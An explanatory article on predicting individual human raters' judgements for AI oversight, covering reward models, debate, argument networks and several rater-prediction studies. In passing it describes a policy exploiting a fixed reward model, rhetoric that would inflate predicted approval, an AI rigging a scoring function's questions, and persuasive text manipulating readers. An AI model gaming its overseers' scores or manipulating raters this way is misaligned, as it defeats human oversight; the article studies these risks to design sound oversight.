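# Predicting the judgements of specific human raters and using the predictions to oversee AI

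## Why predict a particular person's judgement

A rater predictor is a model that estimates how a particular person would answer a question about a piece of AI output, given information about that person. The person is called a rater, meaning someone whose evaluations of AI outputs researchers collect or try to predict. Some proposals for overseeing AI systems would replace raters with rater predictors, so that a program could obtain a person's likely verdict as often as it needs one, including on material no human will read. Nobody has built or tested the whole system, but researchers have built parts of it, most of them for other purposes. The oldest part is the reward model, which developers now routinely use to train language models.

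### Learning a reward from human comparisons

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called the policy, by trial and error. The policy acts and receives a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-reward behaviour becomes more frequent. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write a formula for the reward, such as one that uses a robot's sensor readings to measure how well it scrambled an egg. Having a person score every attempt would take far too long, because training can run to thousands of hours of experience.

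Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, got round this by training a second model to stand in for the person. Their raters watched pairs of video clips of the policy at work, each clip one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, called a tie, or declined to compare. From those choices a reward model learned to attach a number to each moment of behaviour. To connect numbers with choices, the team used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If R₁ and R₂ are the predicted rewards summed over each clip, then

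P(rater prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If two clips have equal total predicted rewards, each has a 50% predicted chance of being chosen. A lead of one point gives clip 1 about a 73% chance, and a lead of three points gives it about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Meanwhile, the policy trains on the predicted rewards, and raters compare new clips of its behaviour.

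The method worked even though the raters saw less than 1% of what the policy did. With 700 comparisons, it nearly matched training on the true reward across eight simulated robotics tasks. With 900 comparisons, collected in less than an hour, it taught a simulated hopping robot to do backflips. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, the policy made progress on most of the seven games but never got past the first level of one, Qbert.

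Contractors supplied most of the comparisons used to fit the model, but the fitting formula has no term for which contractor gave which answer. Christiano and colleagues allowed for human mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, but they used the same 10% for everyone. The standard recipe for language models still pools raters. As *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes it, each annotator has their own probability of preferring one response to another, and the recipe averages these probabilities over all annotators and fits a single reward function to the average. Raj (2026) complains in *PEBS* that the result describes an average rater who matches no actual one.

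### Putting the person back in

A rater predictor keeps the individual in the formula. Its output is

p(answer | item, question, rater information)

The item is whatever the person would look at, such as a paragraph, a piece of code or a step in a proof. The question is what someone would ask them about it. Rater information is anything known about the person that might help predict their answer, such as their earlier answers or their training. The bar means "given", and the model returns a probability for each possible answer.

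Suppose that eight out of ten raters would accept the proof step "*n* is divisible by 4 and by 6, so *n* is divisible by 24", and two would object. The step is wrong, since 12 is divisible by 4 and 6 but not by 24. A pooled model can at best predict 80% acceptance, whereas a good rater predictor identifies the objectors by giving a probability of acceptance near 1 for the eight and near 0 for the other two. If those two are the only ones who have studied number theory, who accepts the step matters much more than how many do. Averaging the rater predictor's outputs recovers the 80%, but the 80% alone isn't enough to work out which raters would object.

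Raters' judgements have an individual component that can be predicted, though the measured amounts are modest. Raj took a shared reward model and fitted a correction for each of 1,394 people in PRISM, a public dataset in which people from 75 countries score chatbot responses from 0 to 100. The correction has two numbers per person, one for how generous they are overall and one for how widely they spread their scores. It cut the typical prediction error from 25.5 points to 23.3, about 8.6%. But shifting or stretching someone's scale never changes which of two responses they are predicted to prefer, so accuracy at predicting those preferences stayed at 68.3%. The experiment is therefore mostly evidence about how people use the scale, and much less about what they would disagree over. Demographic data may also be a poor source of "rater information". Of six characteristics, including age, education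 and politics, only gender had a statistically reliable link with either number, and it accounted for under 2% of the variation in generosity.

*TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to using a working rater predictor in a training loop. Two PhD researchers each rated 2,000 AI-generated research ideas on a five-point scale. *TIGER* trained a separate reward model on each researcher's ratings, froze it, and used its scores to train a small model to propose ideas that the researcher would like. The choice of reward model is the only rater information in this design. On requests outside the reward models' training data, the reward model trained on the first researcher's ratings ordered 76.6% of that researcher's pairs correctly, compared with 74.7% for the one trained on the second researcher's ratings. The gap was wider for the second researcher's pairs, at 80.0% against 74.6%.

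Most of what a model learned about one researcher therefore carried over to the other. Ratings from an AI system, Claude Haiku 4.5, did not carry over in the same way, and a reward model trained on them got 54.4% and 45.8% on the same two people, which is close to chance. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) also suggests that preferences are largely shared. General reward models reach 70–75% on a benchmark of individual preferences with no information about the individual, because what individuals want overlaps so much with common ideas of a clear and useful answer. Simply pasting in a raw user profile does not capture the rest. Individual differences seem small compared with what people share, but they could still be the part worth predicting for oversight if they include the cases where a careful rater disagrees with everyone else. Neither study can settle that, since both concern preferences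 and neither tests whether someone would catch a bad step in an argument.

### Oracles and scoring functions

An oracle is a component that other programs query and whose answers they treat as given. A scoring function is the program that combines predicted judgements with any other rules to produce the score used to train or select a policy.

For example, a policy submits a forty-step proof, and the scoring function goes through it step by step. At step 12, it sends the oracle the text of the step, the question "Do you accept this step?" and the file on rater 17. The oracle, which is a rater predictor, returns 93% for yes, 5% for no and 2% for "not sure". The scoring function requires a predicted probability of at least 90% that rater 17 would say yes to each step, so step 12 passes and the program moves on to step 13. Rater 17 never sees the proof, and the scoring function contains no knowledge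 of mathematics and does not check the 93%.

Christiano and colleagues had already used the word "oracle" in a similar way. In their control experiments, a "synthetic oracle" replaced the human and instantly compared clips by choosing whichever earned more reward in the underlying task. It could not be wrong about the task, because it used the true reward. A rater predictor only estimates a person's judgement, but it does so through the same sort of interface, so a careless design can easily treat its output as equally reliable.

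### From reward predictors to predicted people

A year later, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) moved from a learned reward to a predicted judge. It proposed that two AI systems argue over a question in front of a human, who decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Its central assumption is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, a judge could get honest answers from systems that know far more than the judge does.

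"AI safety via debate" suggests training a model on human verdicts and letting it judge most debates, since people may not have time to judge them all. The paper gives two reasons this should be feasible. Judging a debate ought to be easier than taking part in one, so the predictor can be less capable than the debaters and needs less training data. Anyone can also measure how closely the predictor matches a human by showing both of them the same debate. The suggestion concerns human judges in general rather than a particular person. In the paper's one machine-learning experiment, programs argued over the identity of a handwritten digit by revealing a few pixels, and the judge was an image classifier rather than a model of a human judge.

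Debate has since had mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate improved reward labels on code and logic problems only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. That condition would still apply with a cheaper judge.

A proposal by Tor Økland Barstad on the forum LessWrong centres on systems that predict specific humans' answers from information about those humans. The humans judge arguments divided into linked steps, called argument networks, and a scoring function queries the predictors and combines the predicted answers. Barstad would restrict the questions, for instance to a list that people write in advance, because an AI system that designed a scoring function and chose its questions freely could rig the score in favour of a particular conclusion. To test whether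 the score can be trusted, other AI systems try to make contradictory conclusions both score highly. The proposal is meant for hypothetical future systems with superhuman abilities and includes no experiments. Barstad leaves open how to build the predictors, assuming only that they are accurate often enough to be useful and avoid overconfidence. He calls that assumption non-trivial and describes the approach as something to explore in parallel with others.

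### What a predictor would buy

The most obvious reason to predict a person's judgement is to save their time. In the 2017 experiments, a contractor answered a typical query in three to five seconds, and the team estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours, or $36 of work at the US minimum wage. Judging an argument carefully takes far longer. Barstad imagines a reviewer spending perhaps 30 to 60 minutes on a single small step, including time to have terms explained and to double-check. At half an hour each, 5,000 judgements would take 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person. A predictor would help here only if it could learn from a small number of such judgements. This is difficult, and researchers have studied the problem directly, using judgements that people needed time to reach.

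A separate problem is that some arguments are too long for anyone to read. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. In a debate, the two sides follow one disputed line of the proof until they reach an inference small enough for the judge to check, and the judge never reads the rest. With a predictor, one could instead collect a predicted verdict on every step, but this shares a weakness with debate. Irving and colleagues consider a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can follow only three at a time, and they concede that judges who see so little of an argument at once may be weaker or more prone to error. Predicted verdicts would be no more reliable than the verdicts these judges would give themselves.

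Predictors could also keep people away from persuasive material, since no one has to read the text if a program judges it. A capable AI system with bad aims might talk a human into something dangerous through text alone. Irving and colleagues think a single short sentence is unlikely to do this, so they would keep statements short and reward the opposing debater for exposing any attempt. Barstad would go further and hide the content of arguments from the operators by default.

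Predicting a rater's judgement instead of showing them the material protects the rater, but it does much less to protect the score. Suppose a step contains rhetoric that would get a yes from rater 17 whether or not the step is sound. A faithful predictor will return a high probability of yes, so the rhetoric raises the score just as it would if rater 17 had read it. Nobody can check the predictions on material considered too dangerous to show a human, because checking them would require showing it to the rater.

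The last reason is the only one that requires predicting a particular person. People may differ in how well they judge arguments, and Irving and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the better judges if they can be identified. They cite psychological research in which tests of cognitive ability and open-mindedness partly predicted how much people's prior beliefs affected their view of an argument's logic. Barstad suggests using the predictors to find the better judges, by searching for pairs of contradictory claims that a given person would accept and preferring people for whom such pairs are hard to find.

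These differences between raters may not be stable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that, in two datasets, annotators' demographic, psychological and behavioural characteristics hardly helped to predict how inconsistent each annotator was. Inconsistency seemed to depend on the combination of person and topic, and the analysis concludes that it is not a stable trait one could screen for in advance. The datasets contained ratings of harm and preference, so some people may still be reliably better at checking proofs, but the finding counts against giving each rater one reliability score and using it everywhere. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that the same rater's labels also shift with their condition while they work. If that effect is large, there is no single answer to what a particular rater would say, and the rater information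 would have to include the rater's condition at the time.

### Two ways to be wrong

A predictor error occurs when the predictor is wrong about what the rater would say. In one variant of the 2017 experiments, for example, the team gathered comparisons only at the start of training, then left the reward model fixed while the policy kept changing. On the video game Pong, this sometimes produced a policy that had learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the same rally repeated endlessly. The comparisons came from the synthetic oracle, so human mistakes could not have caused this. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward, and the policy had found behaviour that scored well on that part.

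A rater error is a case where the rater would give the wrong answer, whether or not the predictor predicts it. If rater 17 would accept the false step about divisibility by 24, a perfect predictor will predict that, and the step will pass. Comparing predictions with the rater's real answers exposes predictor errors, but it can't expose this mistake because the prediction and the answer agree. Catching it requires an independent way of knowing that the step is false. The two kinds of error can also cancel. If a predictor wrongly predicts that rater 17 would object, the false step is blocked and the score is right by luck. More data from rater 17 would make that predictor more accurate, and the false step would then pass.

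## Choosing which judgement to predict

Rater 17's judgement of a step depends on the conditions under which they make it. They might glance at the step that infers divisibility by 24 from divisibility by 4 and by 6 and accept it. With ten minutes and a pencil, they might try a few numbers, find that 12 is a counterexample, and reject it. Both answers are the rater's own. A predictor trained on their quick answers will pass the step and one trained on their slow answers will block it, even though each can be perfectly accurate about the answers it was trained to predict.

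Designers therefore have to choose which judgement to predict before they collect data. Time is the obvious thing to fix, but they must also decide whether the rater answers alone or after talking to someone, and whether a yes or no is enough. The most ambitious proposals aim to predict what a better-informed version of the rater would say, which is an answer no rater has ever given.

### Quick answers and slow ones

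For oversight, a person's slow, considered judgement looks like a better target than their quick one, but it is expensive to collect. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) proposed gathering many fast judgements and a few slow ones, then training an algorithm on both to predict the slow ones. One of its examples is a student choosing video lectures. A site that learns from clicks and likes is learning from snap judgements, but a lecture can look useful at first and still be full of errors that take five hours of fact-checking to find. Collecting millions of five-hour judgements would be too expensive. A person's opinion after 30 seconds is quick to collect, though, and is often similar to their considered one.

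The team did not expect high accuracy, but they wanted an algorithm that predicts confidently where it has learned a pattern and gives well-calibrated, uncertain answers elsewhere. *Predicting Slow Judgments*, a page from Ought, the research organisation that ran the project with Oxford researchers, explains that this matters for safety because a system that can recognise an unfamiliar case can ask a human for guidance.

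Participants did two tasks, giving every answer as a probability. In Fermi comparisons, they judged whether one quantity was smaller than another, using rough mental estimates and no internet. Some questions were simple, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. Others involved the product of unrelated quantities, such as the population of Moscow and the angle between a clock's hands at 1:45. In the Politifact task, participants used a search engine to judge whether a statement by an American politician or journalist was true. Professional fact-checkers' rulings served as the correct answers.

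Participants answered each question three times. For a Fermi comparison they had 15 seconds for a fast judgement, another 60 to revise it for a medium one, and another 180 for a slow one. For Politifact the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. Participants could stop early, so some "slow" judgements took only half a minute. The main experiment used volunteers recruited through social media, because the team struggled to find a payment scheme on Amazon's Mechanical Turk that rewarded effort without also rewarding people for looking up the Fermi answers. The experiment produced 18,577 Fermi judgements and 7,974 Politifact ones, but the median participant answered only five questions in either task.

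The algorithms then predicted slow judgements that the team had held back. Most of the algorithms used collaborative filtering, the technique that predicts how someone will rate a film from the ratings of similar people. Two standard versions, KNN and SVD, treated each person at each time limit as a separate user, and two neural versions learned a description of every person and question. A simpler method, hierarchical regression, pooled everyone's answers to a question and tracked how they changed over time, ignoring who had given them and what the question said. To imitate a project that could collect few slow judgements, the team also hid most of them during training. In the most extreme case, only 3% of person-question pairs still had a slow answer.

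The scores are mean squared errors, so lower is better:

| Method | Fermi, no extra hiding | Fermi, 3% kept | Politifact, no extra hiding | Politifact, 3% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical regression | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| SVD | 0.102 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.127 |
| KNN | 0.115 | 0.134 | 0.127 | 0.133 |
| Neural filtering | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.129 |
| Linear neural filtering | 0.137 | 0.141 | 0.131 | 0.135 |
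| Always guess 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Average answer, given the truth | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| The truth, with full confidence | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 |

Always guessing 50% gives a root-mean-square error of about 37 percentage points. The best method, which ignores the rater's identity, reduced this only to 31 points on Fermi comparisons and 35 on Politifact.

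The bottom two rows come from "clairvoyant" models, which had the correct answers. One predicted that everyone would state the truth with full confidence, and did much worse than guessing 50%, because people are often unsure and sometimes wrong. The other predicted people's average answer to true statements or to false ones, depending on which kind it was given, and did better than any real algorithm on Politifact. Knowing the truth therefore helps predict a person's judgement, but only when combined with an estimate of how close that person is likely to get to it.

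Evans and colleagues blamed their dataset for their weak results. Slow judgements were more accurate than fast ones, but by less than they had hoped. Differences between people were hard to tell from noise, which left little for collaborative filtering to learn from. When the team grouped participants by accuracy on one half of the data and checked them on the other half, they could not rule out that the best two-thirds were all equally good. Each task also had fewer than 2,500 questions, too few for an algorithm to learn from a question's wording how hard people find it, and the language models they tried overfitted. For future work they recommended tasks that need more research, many more answers per person, and answers that are more informative than a probability that a statement is true.

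With only 3% of the slow answers left, SVD kept about 70% of its advantage over guessing on Fermi comparisons. A small number of Barstad's reviews of half an hour or more might not help as much. The team's first complaint was that fast and slow answers were too alike, and fast answers will always substitute well for slow ones when the two hardly differ. The cases that matter for oversight are those where they do differ, as with the step about 24.

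### Discussion and stated confidence

The team had started a third task, in which researchers judged how useful machine-learning papers were for their own work, but volunteers supplied too little data. For *TASTE*, a 2026 benchmark from Anthropic, Baig, Joren and Benton collected similar judgements from ten paid AI safety researchers. The researchers scored 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, in sets of three, and rated their confidence in each set as weak, medium or strong. Four researchers scored each set alone, with 90 minutes for every five sets. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements for an hour per five sets, and revised their scores.

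To see whether this improved the judgements, the team measured how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the other pair. The other pair had not taken part in the conversation, so the rate of agreement would not rise just because partners had persuaded each other.

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
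| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Agreement rose from 53% to 68% only with both discussion and the confidence filter. With discussion alone it was about chance, and with the filter alone it was 59%. The 68% covers only 65 of the 353 comparisons, so the procedure selected cases where researchers already came closer to agreeing, rather than making them agree in general. That is fine for building a benchmark, but a scoring function also has to handle the other four-fifths or so of cases.

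For the final benchmark, the team also required the researcher's scores for the two proposals to differ by at least two points out of five, and limited how often any proposal could appear. That left 92 pairs. In these pairs, other researchers' scores agreed with the recorded preference 77% of the time. Two of the ten researchers supplied 65 of the 92 preferences, so the benchmark mostly reflects their preferences.

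AI models did badly on it. Anthropic's Fable 5 came first with 60%, followed by Moonshot's Kimi K3 with 59%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came last of nineteen with 41%. Chance moves a score on 92 pairs by about five points in either direction, and only Fable 5's score could be distinguished from a coin toss, and only narrowly. Fable 5's score rose with longer reasoning, from 48% at the lowest effort setting to 60% at the highest.

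The main test asked models to predict one specific researcher's score after discussion, but the prompt described only the researcher's group and the marking instructions. Asking for the model's own opinion instead made no difference to Fable 5 and raised Anthropic's Opus 5 from 51% to 62%. When Baig and colleagues added examples of the researchers' earlier scores and comments, Kimi K3 rose from 59% to 66% and Opus 5 fell from 51% to 41%. The models' written justifications suggest that examples didn't help reliably because models often relied on simple rules, such as which techniques a given researcher tends to favour.

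Each proposal answered a question, and researchers were instructed to judge the proposal itself, not how well it answered. Models had the same instructions but also erred by giving weight to the question. Hiding the question improved their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same one. The raters' instructions are part of the judgement to be predicted, and a predictor can fail to follow them even when they are in its input.

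Confidence can be part of the prediction target as well as a filter on the data. Barstad's *Alignment with argument networks and assessment predictions* proposes letting raters give a confidence range or rank several claims by how sure they are. The scoring function would then use both the confidence a rater would probably state and the predictor's confidence in its own prediction. If a predictor gives a 95% chance that rater 17 accepts a step, the rater might be sure of that verdict or hold it with little confidence. Predicting only the verdict doesn't distinguish these cases, which most designers would want to treat differently. In the 2018 data, confident fast judgements were less likely to change with more time, which is some evidence that the difference is informative. Stated confidence might therefore show where a fast judgement is enough.

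Other choices about how raters make their judgements also change what the predictor learns to predict. Barstad would have raters practise on test items before judging real ones. They would preferably not know what the wider argument was about, so that their view of its conclusion could not influence how they judged a step. He also points out that "Do you agree that...?" can be a leading question.

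### Predicting a group

The TASTE researchers talked in pairs but still gave separate scores. A more radical choice is to predict the outcome of the conversation, which *A proposal for importing society's values* suggests. Leike published the proposal in March 2023 on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. He had worked on the 2017 reward-model experiments and was then co-leading alignment work at OpenAI, but he offers the proposal as an idea for discussion, not as his employer's plan. It concerns questions of value, such as whether a chatbot should refuse to tell a racist joke and what it should say to someone who asks about abortion. Leike expects AI systems to become involved in harder decisions later, including which scientific research to pursue and which drugs are safe to approve.

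He calls the method simulated deliberative democracy. Randomly selected citizens meet in small assemblies, known as mini-publics, and deliberate on value-laden questions. A language model learns from the records of these meetings. When a new question comes up, the model simulates how such an assembly would deliberate on it. Real assemblies are slow and expensive, so simulating them saves time and money, as predicting a single rater's judgements does.

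Predicting a group's judgement has some advantages, because people catch each other's misreadings and no single person's oddities decide the result. But the predictor must anticipate not only what each member thinks but also who says what to whom, and whether anyone changes their mind. Predicting each member's vote separately and counting the votes would be simpler, but it would leave out the deliberation. A group verdict would also hide a lone objection from someone who has studied number theory, unless that person persuaded the others.

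Other critics object even to an accurate simulation. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) argues that some parts of the democratic process are valuable in themselves, so automating them loses something even when the resulting decisions are good. It says language models should stay well clear of formal democratic decision-making, where people with competing interests need a fair and transparent procedure, but can be useful in informal public debate. This objection has force for Leike's questions about abortion or research priorities, but very little for a proof step such as whether 24 divides *n*, because nobody has a right to be consulted about that.

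### Answers that nobody has given

Leike's proposal is subtitled "Building towards Coherent Extrapolated Volition with language models". The phrase comes from Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which proposed a goal for a very powerful AI system. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* summarises it as the wishes of an idealised humanity that "knew more, thought faster" and lived up to its own hopes for itself. In Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the idealised people would know everything the AI knows, think as fast as it does, consider all the arguments, and understand and control themselves much better. The AI would act on whatever most people, changed in this way, would agree on.

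A rater predictor could apply the idea to a single person and predict what rater 17 would say if they were better informed and more careful. Much of what goes wrong in human judgement is ordinary carelessness, which there seems little point in reproducing. When Baig and colleagues reviewed recordings of the TASTE discussions, they traced 17% of disagreements to someone misreading the proposal, 6% to both researchers finding the text confusing, and 9% to someone not knowing of relevant earlier work. More time and a good literature search would fix most of these.

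The other disagreements would be harder to resolve. Another 23% came from different expectations about empirical questions, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from giving different weight to importance, novelty and tractability. An idealised researcher who "knew more" could settle the empirical disputes only by knowing the results of experiments nobody has run. The disputes over weights might remain however much the researcher knew. "Idealised" could therefore describe a researcher who has reread a paragraph or one who is close to omniscient, and a designer has to say which one's judgement the predictor should aim for.

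The central objection is that nobody can observe an idealised answer. We can test a prediction that rater 17 would reject a step after ten minutes' thought by giving rater 17 ten minutes, but nobody can test a prediction that rater 17 would reject it after understanding everything the AI understands. When the real rater 17 disagrees with the idealised prediction, the predictor may be wrong or the rater may not yet be wise enough. No data can decide between the two, so a designer who likes a surprising prediction can always attribute the disagreement to the rater.

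Training is also a problem, because a predictor learns from answers people have given, and none of those come from vastly better-informed people. Commenters on *Alignment do what I would have wanted you to do*, a LessWrong post about a single-person version of Yudkowsky's idea, raise this objection to asking a language model for what such people would write. Any "fusion power plant blueprints" on the internet are fictional or wrong, since nobody knows how to build a working fusion plant, so a model that accurately predicts text would produce a convincing fake. If asked for the verdict of an all-knowing rater 17, it might similarly produce what people imagine such a verdict would sound like.

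A compromise is to predict what raters would say under better conditions, but only conditions that someone can arrange. Raters can have an extra hour, a search engine, a colleague to argue with or a tutorial on divisibility, and their answers are then real data. The slow judgements of 2018 and the revised scores in TASTE are both small idealisations like this. So are Leike's mini-publics, which a researcher could check by convening a real assembly on a question the model had never seen. Going further means extrapolating, for example by guessing that if an hour moved an answer in one direction, a year would move it further. That may be reasonable for misreadings, but it is much more doubtful for a subtle argument, where a rater could be persuaded in the second hour and notice the flaw only in the tenth.

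### The noise ceiling

Even when anyone can observe the target, the best possible predictor will sometimes be wrong, because people do not always answer the same question the same way. The highest accuracy any predictor can reach is called the noise ceiling, and it is easy to miscalculate.

Suppose rater 17 has a settled yes-or-no answer to every question but gives the opposite answer by mistake 10% of the time, with each mistake independent of the others. If they answer every question twice, their two answers will agree 82% of the time, because both are settled answers 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both are mistakes 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). A perfect predictor, which always gives the settled answer, matches the rater 90% of the time. It is more accurate than using the rater's previous answer as the prediction, because that answer may itself have been a mistake.

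The ceiling is therefore 90%, not 82%. Some researchers, including those who simulate people from long interviews, report normalised accuracy, which is the predictor's accuracy divided by the person's agreement with themselves. On this measure, the perfect predictor for rater 17 would score 0.90 / 0.82, or about 110%. A predictor that was right 82% of the time would score 100%, even though its accuracy could still rise by eight percentage points.

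More generally, if the rater gives their settled answer with probability *p*, their self-agreement is

a = p² + (1 − p)²

The ceiling *p* is higher than *a* by (2p − 1)(1 − p), which is positive whenever *p* lies strictly between one half and one. The ratio peaks at about 121%, when *p* is roughly 0.71. Anyone who has measured self-agreement can work back to the ceiling:

p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

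With a = 0.82, this gives 0.9 again. The formula assumes that the rater slips equally often on every question, and it overestimates the ceiling if they don't. A rater who never slips on half the questions and slips 20% of the time on the rest also has a true ceiling of 90%, but their self-agreement is 84% and the formula gives about 91%. Raters will also look more consistent than they are if they remember their earlier answers and repeat them, slips included.

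Another possible target is the rater's settled answer. If rater 17's slips are independent, asking them the same question on three separate occasions and taking the majority would recover their settled answer 97.2% of the time. This would raise the ceiling for a predictor tested against those majorities from 90% to 97.2%, but each label would require three answers instead of one. Repeating the question removes only slips, so it would not correct rater 17 if their settled view were mistakenly that 24 divides *n*.

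The 77% in TASTE measures how often different researchers agree with each other, so it is not a noise ceiling in this sense. A predictor that modelled one researcher's tastes well could in principle beat it. To find out by how much, someone would have to ask the same researchers to score the same proposals again once they had forgotten their first answers.

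## Describing the rater and training the predictor

The scoring function sent the predictor the file on rater 17 with its query about step 12 of the proof. Someone has to decide what goes into that file and train a predictor that can use it. The file could contain just an identity number or the transcript of a two-hour interview. The options differ in how well they predict the rater's answers, how much work they require from the rater, and what they reveal about the rater.

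| What stands for the rater | What the rater has to provide | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Identity number | Enough ratings to learn from | Little by itself, but it links all their ratings together |
| Demographics | A short form | Membership of groups, some of which face discrimination |
| Survey answers | A questionnaire | Opinions and past experiences |
| Past ratings | Ratings the project may already have | Whatever views the ratings imply |
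| Written value profile | Nothing beyond past ratings, if a model writes it | A guess at their values, in plain words |
| Reasons for past ratings | Several extra minutes per rating | How they think and where they are unsure |
| Interface records | Nothing extra, since software logs them | Pace, hesitation, every click and selection |
| Long interview | Hours | Their life story, and parts of other people's |

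### What rater information is worth

Developers usually train a predictor that returns probabilities on log loss. The loss depends only on the probability that the predictor gave to the answer the rater went on to choose:

loss = −log₂ p(the rater's actual answer)

The unit of loss is the bit. On a yes-or-no question, a 50% guess has a loss of 1 bit whichever way the rater answers. Suppose the predictor uses the file on rater 17 to assign yes an 80% chance. If rater 17 says yes, the loss is 0.32 bits, so the file reduced the loss by 0.68 bits. If rater 17 says no, the loss is 2.32 bits, 1.32 more than the guess. If rater 17 says yes to four out of five questions like this one, the average loss is 0.72 bits, 0.28 less than the guess.

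Log loss rewards honest probabilities because no forecast does better on average than the true frequency. If the rater says yes with probability *q* and the predictor forecasts *p*, the average loss is

L(p) = −q log₂ p − (1 − q) log₂(1 − p)

This curve is lowest at *p* = *q* and rises on both sides. When *q* is 0.8, the average loss is 0.72 bits for a forecast of 80% and 1 bit for a forecast of 50%. For a forecast of 99% it is 1.34 bits, because the loss is 6.6 bits on the one answer in five that goes the other way.

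Some other scores reward exaggeration. Suppose the penalty were the distance between the forecast and the answer, with yes counting as 1 and no as 0. For steps that rater 17 has an 80% chance of accepting, the predictor would do best by always forecasting 100%, and a scoring function that passes steps with forecasts of 90% or higher would then pass them. Log loss removes that incentive, but only on the kind of data used in training, so someone still has to check the probabilities on new material.

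We can measure the value of the file in the same units. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of a model with a description of each rater and another copy without it, then tested both on raters that neither had seen. The description's usable information is the amount by which it lowers the average loss. In the example where eight raters in ten accept the false step about 24, the pooled prediction of 80% has an average loss of 0.72 bits per answer, and a perfect rater predictor has a loss of zero. A file could therefore provide at most 0.72 bits of usable information on that question, and none if all raters agreed. The amount also depends on the model, since a transcript provides little usable information to a model that can't draw the right inferences from it.

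### Giving each rater their own parameters

The simplest design identifies each rater only by a number, with no description, and learns the rest from their ratings. A shared network turns the item into a list of features, and a separate final layer for each rater, called a head, turns those features into probabilities for that rater's answers. A rating from rater 17 adjusts head 17 and the shared network but not the other heads. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) describes a 2022 model of this kind by Davani and colleagues. The model predicted every annotator's rating, combined the predictions into a majority vote, and used the spread between them as a measure of uncertainty.

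A head needs data, though. Someone who has rated very little gets a poorly fitted head, and a new rater has none. Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-RUBRIC*, share more of the work between raters. Their 24 raters were professional annotators who judged conversations between users and IT-help chatbots. First, GPT-3.5 read a conversation and answered nine multiple-choice questions about it, on matters such as naturalness, citations, conciseness and the user's overall satisfaction. The team kept the probability it gave to every option, not just its top choice. A small network then converted this list of probabilities, *x*, into a prediction for rater *a*. Leaving out a constant term, its first layer is

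z = σ((W + Wᵃ) x)

Here σ is a fixed nonlinear function, W is the set of weights shared by all raters, and Wᵃ is a correction for rater *a*. If the correction is zero, the layer uses only the shared weights for rater *a*. The later layers also add a personal correction to shared weights, and the last one returns probabilities for rater *a*'s answer to each question. Training minimised log loss on all nine questions at first, then on overall satisfaction alone.

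The team trained the network on 741 ratings of simulated conversations and tested it on 223 real ones. Raters scored satisfaction from 1 to 4, and guessing the same number every time gave a typical error of 0.82 points. GPT-3.5's own satisfaction rating had an error of 0.90, and the full system had an error of 0.42. Without the personal corrections, the error rose to 0.60 and the correlation with raters' scores fell from 0.35 to 0.20. Removing these corrections hurt performance more than removing either stage of training.

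Those error figures call for some caution. On the simulated conversations, Hashemi and colleagues report an error of 0.40 and a correlation of 0.40. If both figures cover the same answers, a predictor with half the error of a constant guess must have a correlation of nearly 0.9, because a prediction with correlation *r* cannot have a squared error below (1 − r²) times the variance. The mismatch may arise because the two measures pool the raters differently. Both measures got worse on the real conversations when the corrections were removed, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

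When the team also gave the network each rater's real answers to the other eight questions, the correlation on real conversations rose to 0.72. Much of the difficulty was therefore in predicting how a rater would judge the citations or the length, and less was in predicting how they would combine those judgements. For a proof, asking rater 17 a few narrow questions about a step before predicting their overall verdict might similarly help, although it would use some of the time the predictor is meant to save.

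### Demographics and survey answers

A model that reads a written description of a new rater can predict their answers immediately. Fleisig and colleagues tried this on potentially offensive online comments. Five raters had scored each comment from 0 to 4, and each rater had scored about 20 comments. The model read a few sentences about the rater, followed by the comment. One sentence might give the rater's age, race, education and politics, and another might say which websites they used, whether they had been a target of toxic comments, and whether they thought such comments were a problem.

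| Information given with the comment | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 0.88 |
| Identity number | 0.92 |
| Demographics | 0.79 |
| Survey answers | 0.79 |
| Demographics and survey answers | 0.69 |
| Demographics, survey answers and identity number | 0.74 |

The identity number made predictions worse, probably because the model received it as text. A language model starts with no information about "Reader 4,512", and 20 ratings give it few chances to learn. On the same dataset, an earlier model by Gordon and colleagues reached an error of 0.61 with demographics and identity numbers, while Fleisig's model reached 0.80 with the equivalent information. Identity numbers can evidently help, provided the model learns something useful for each one.

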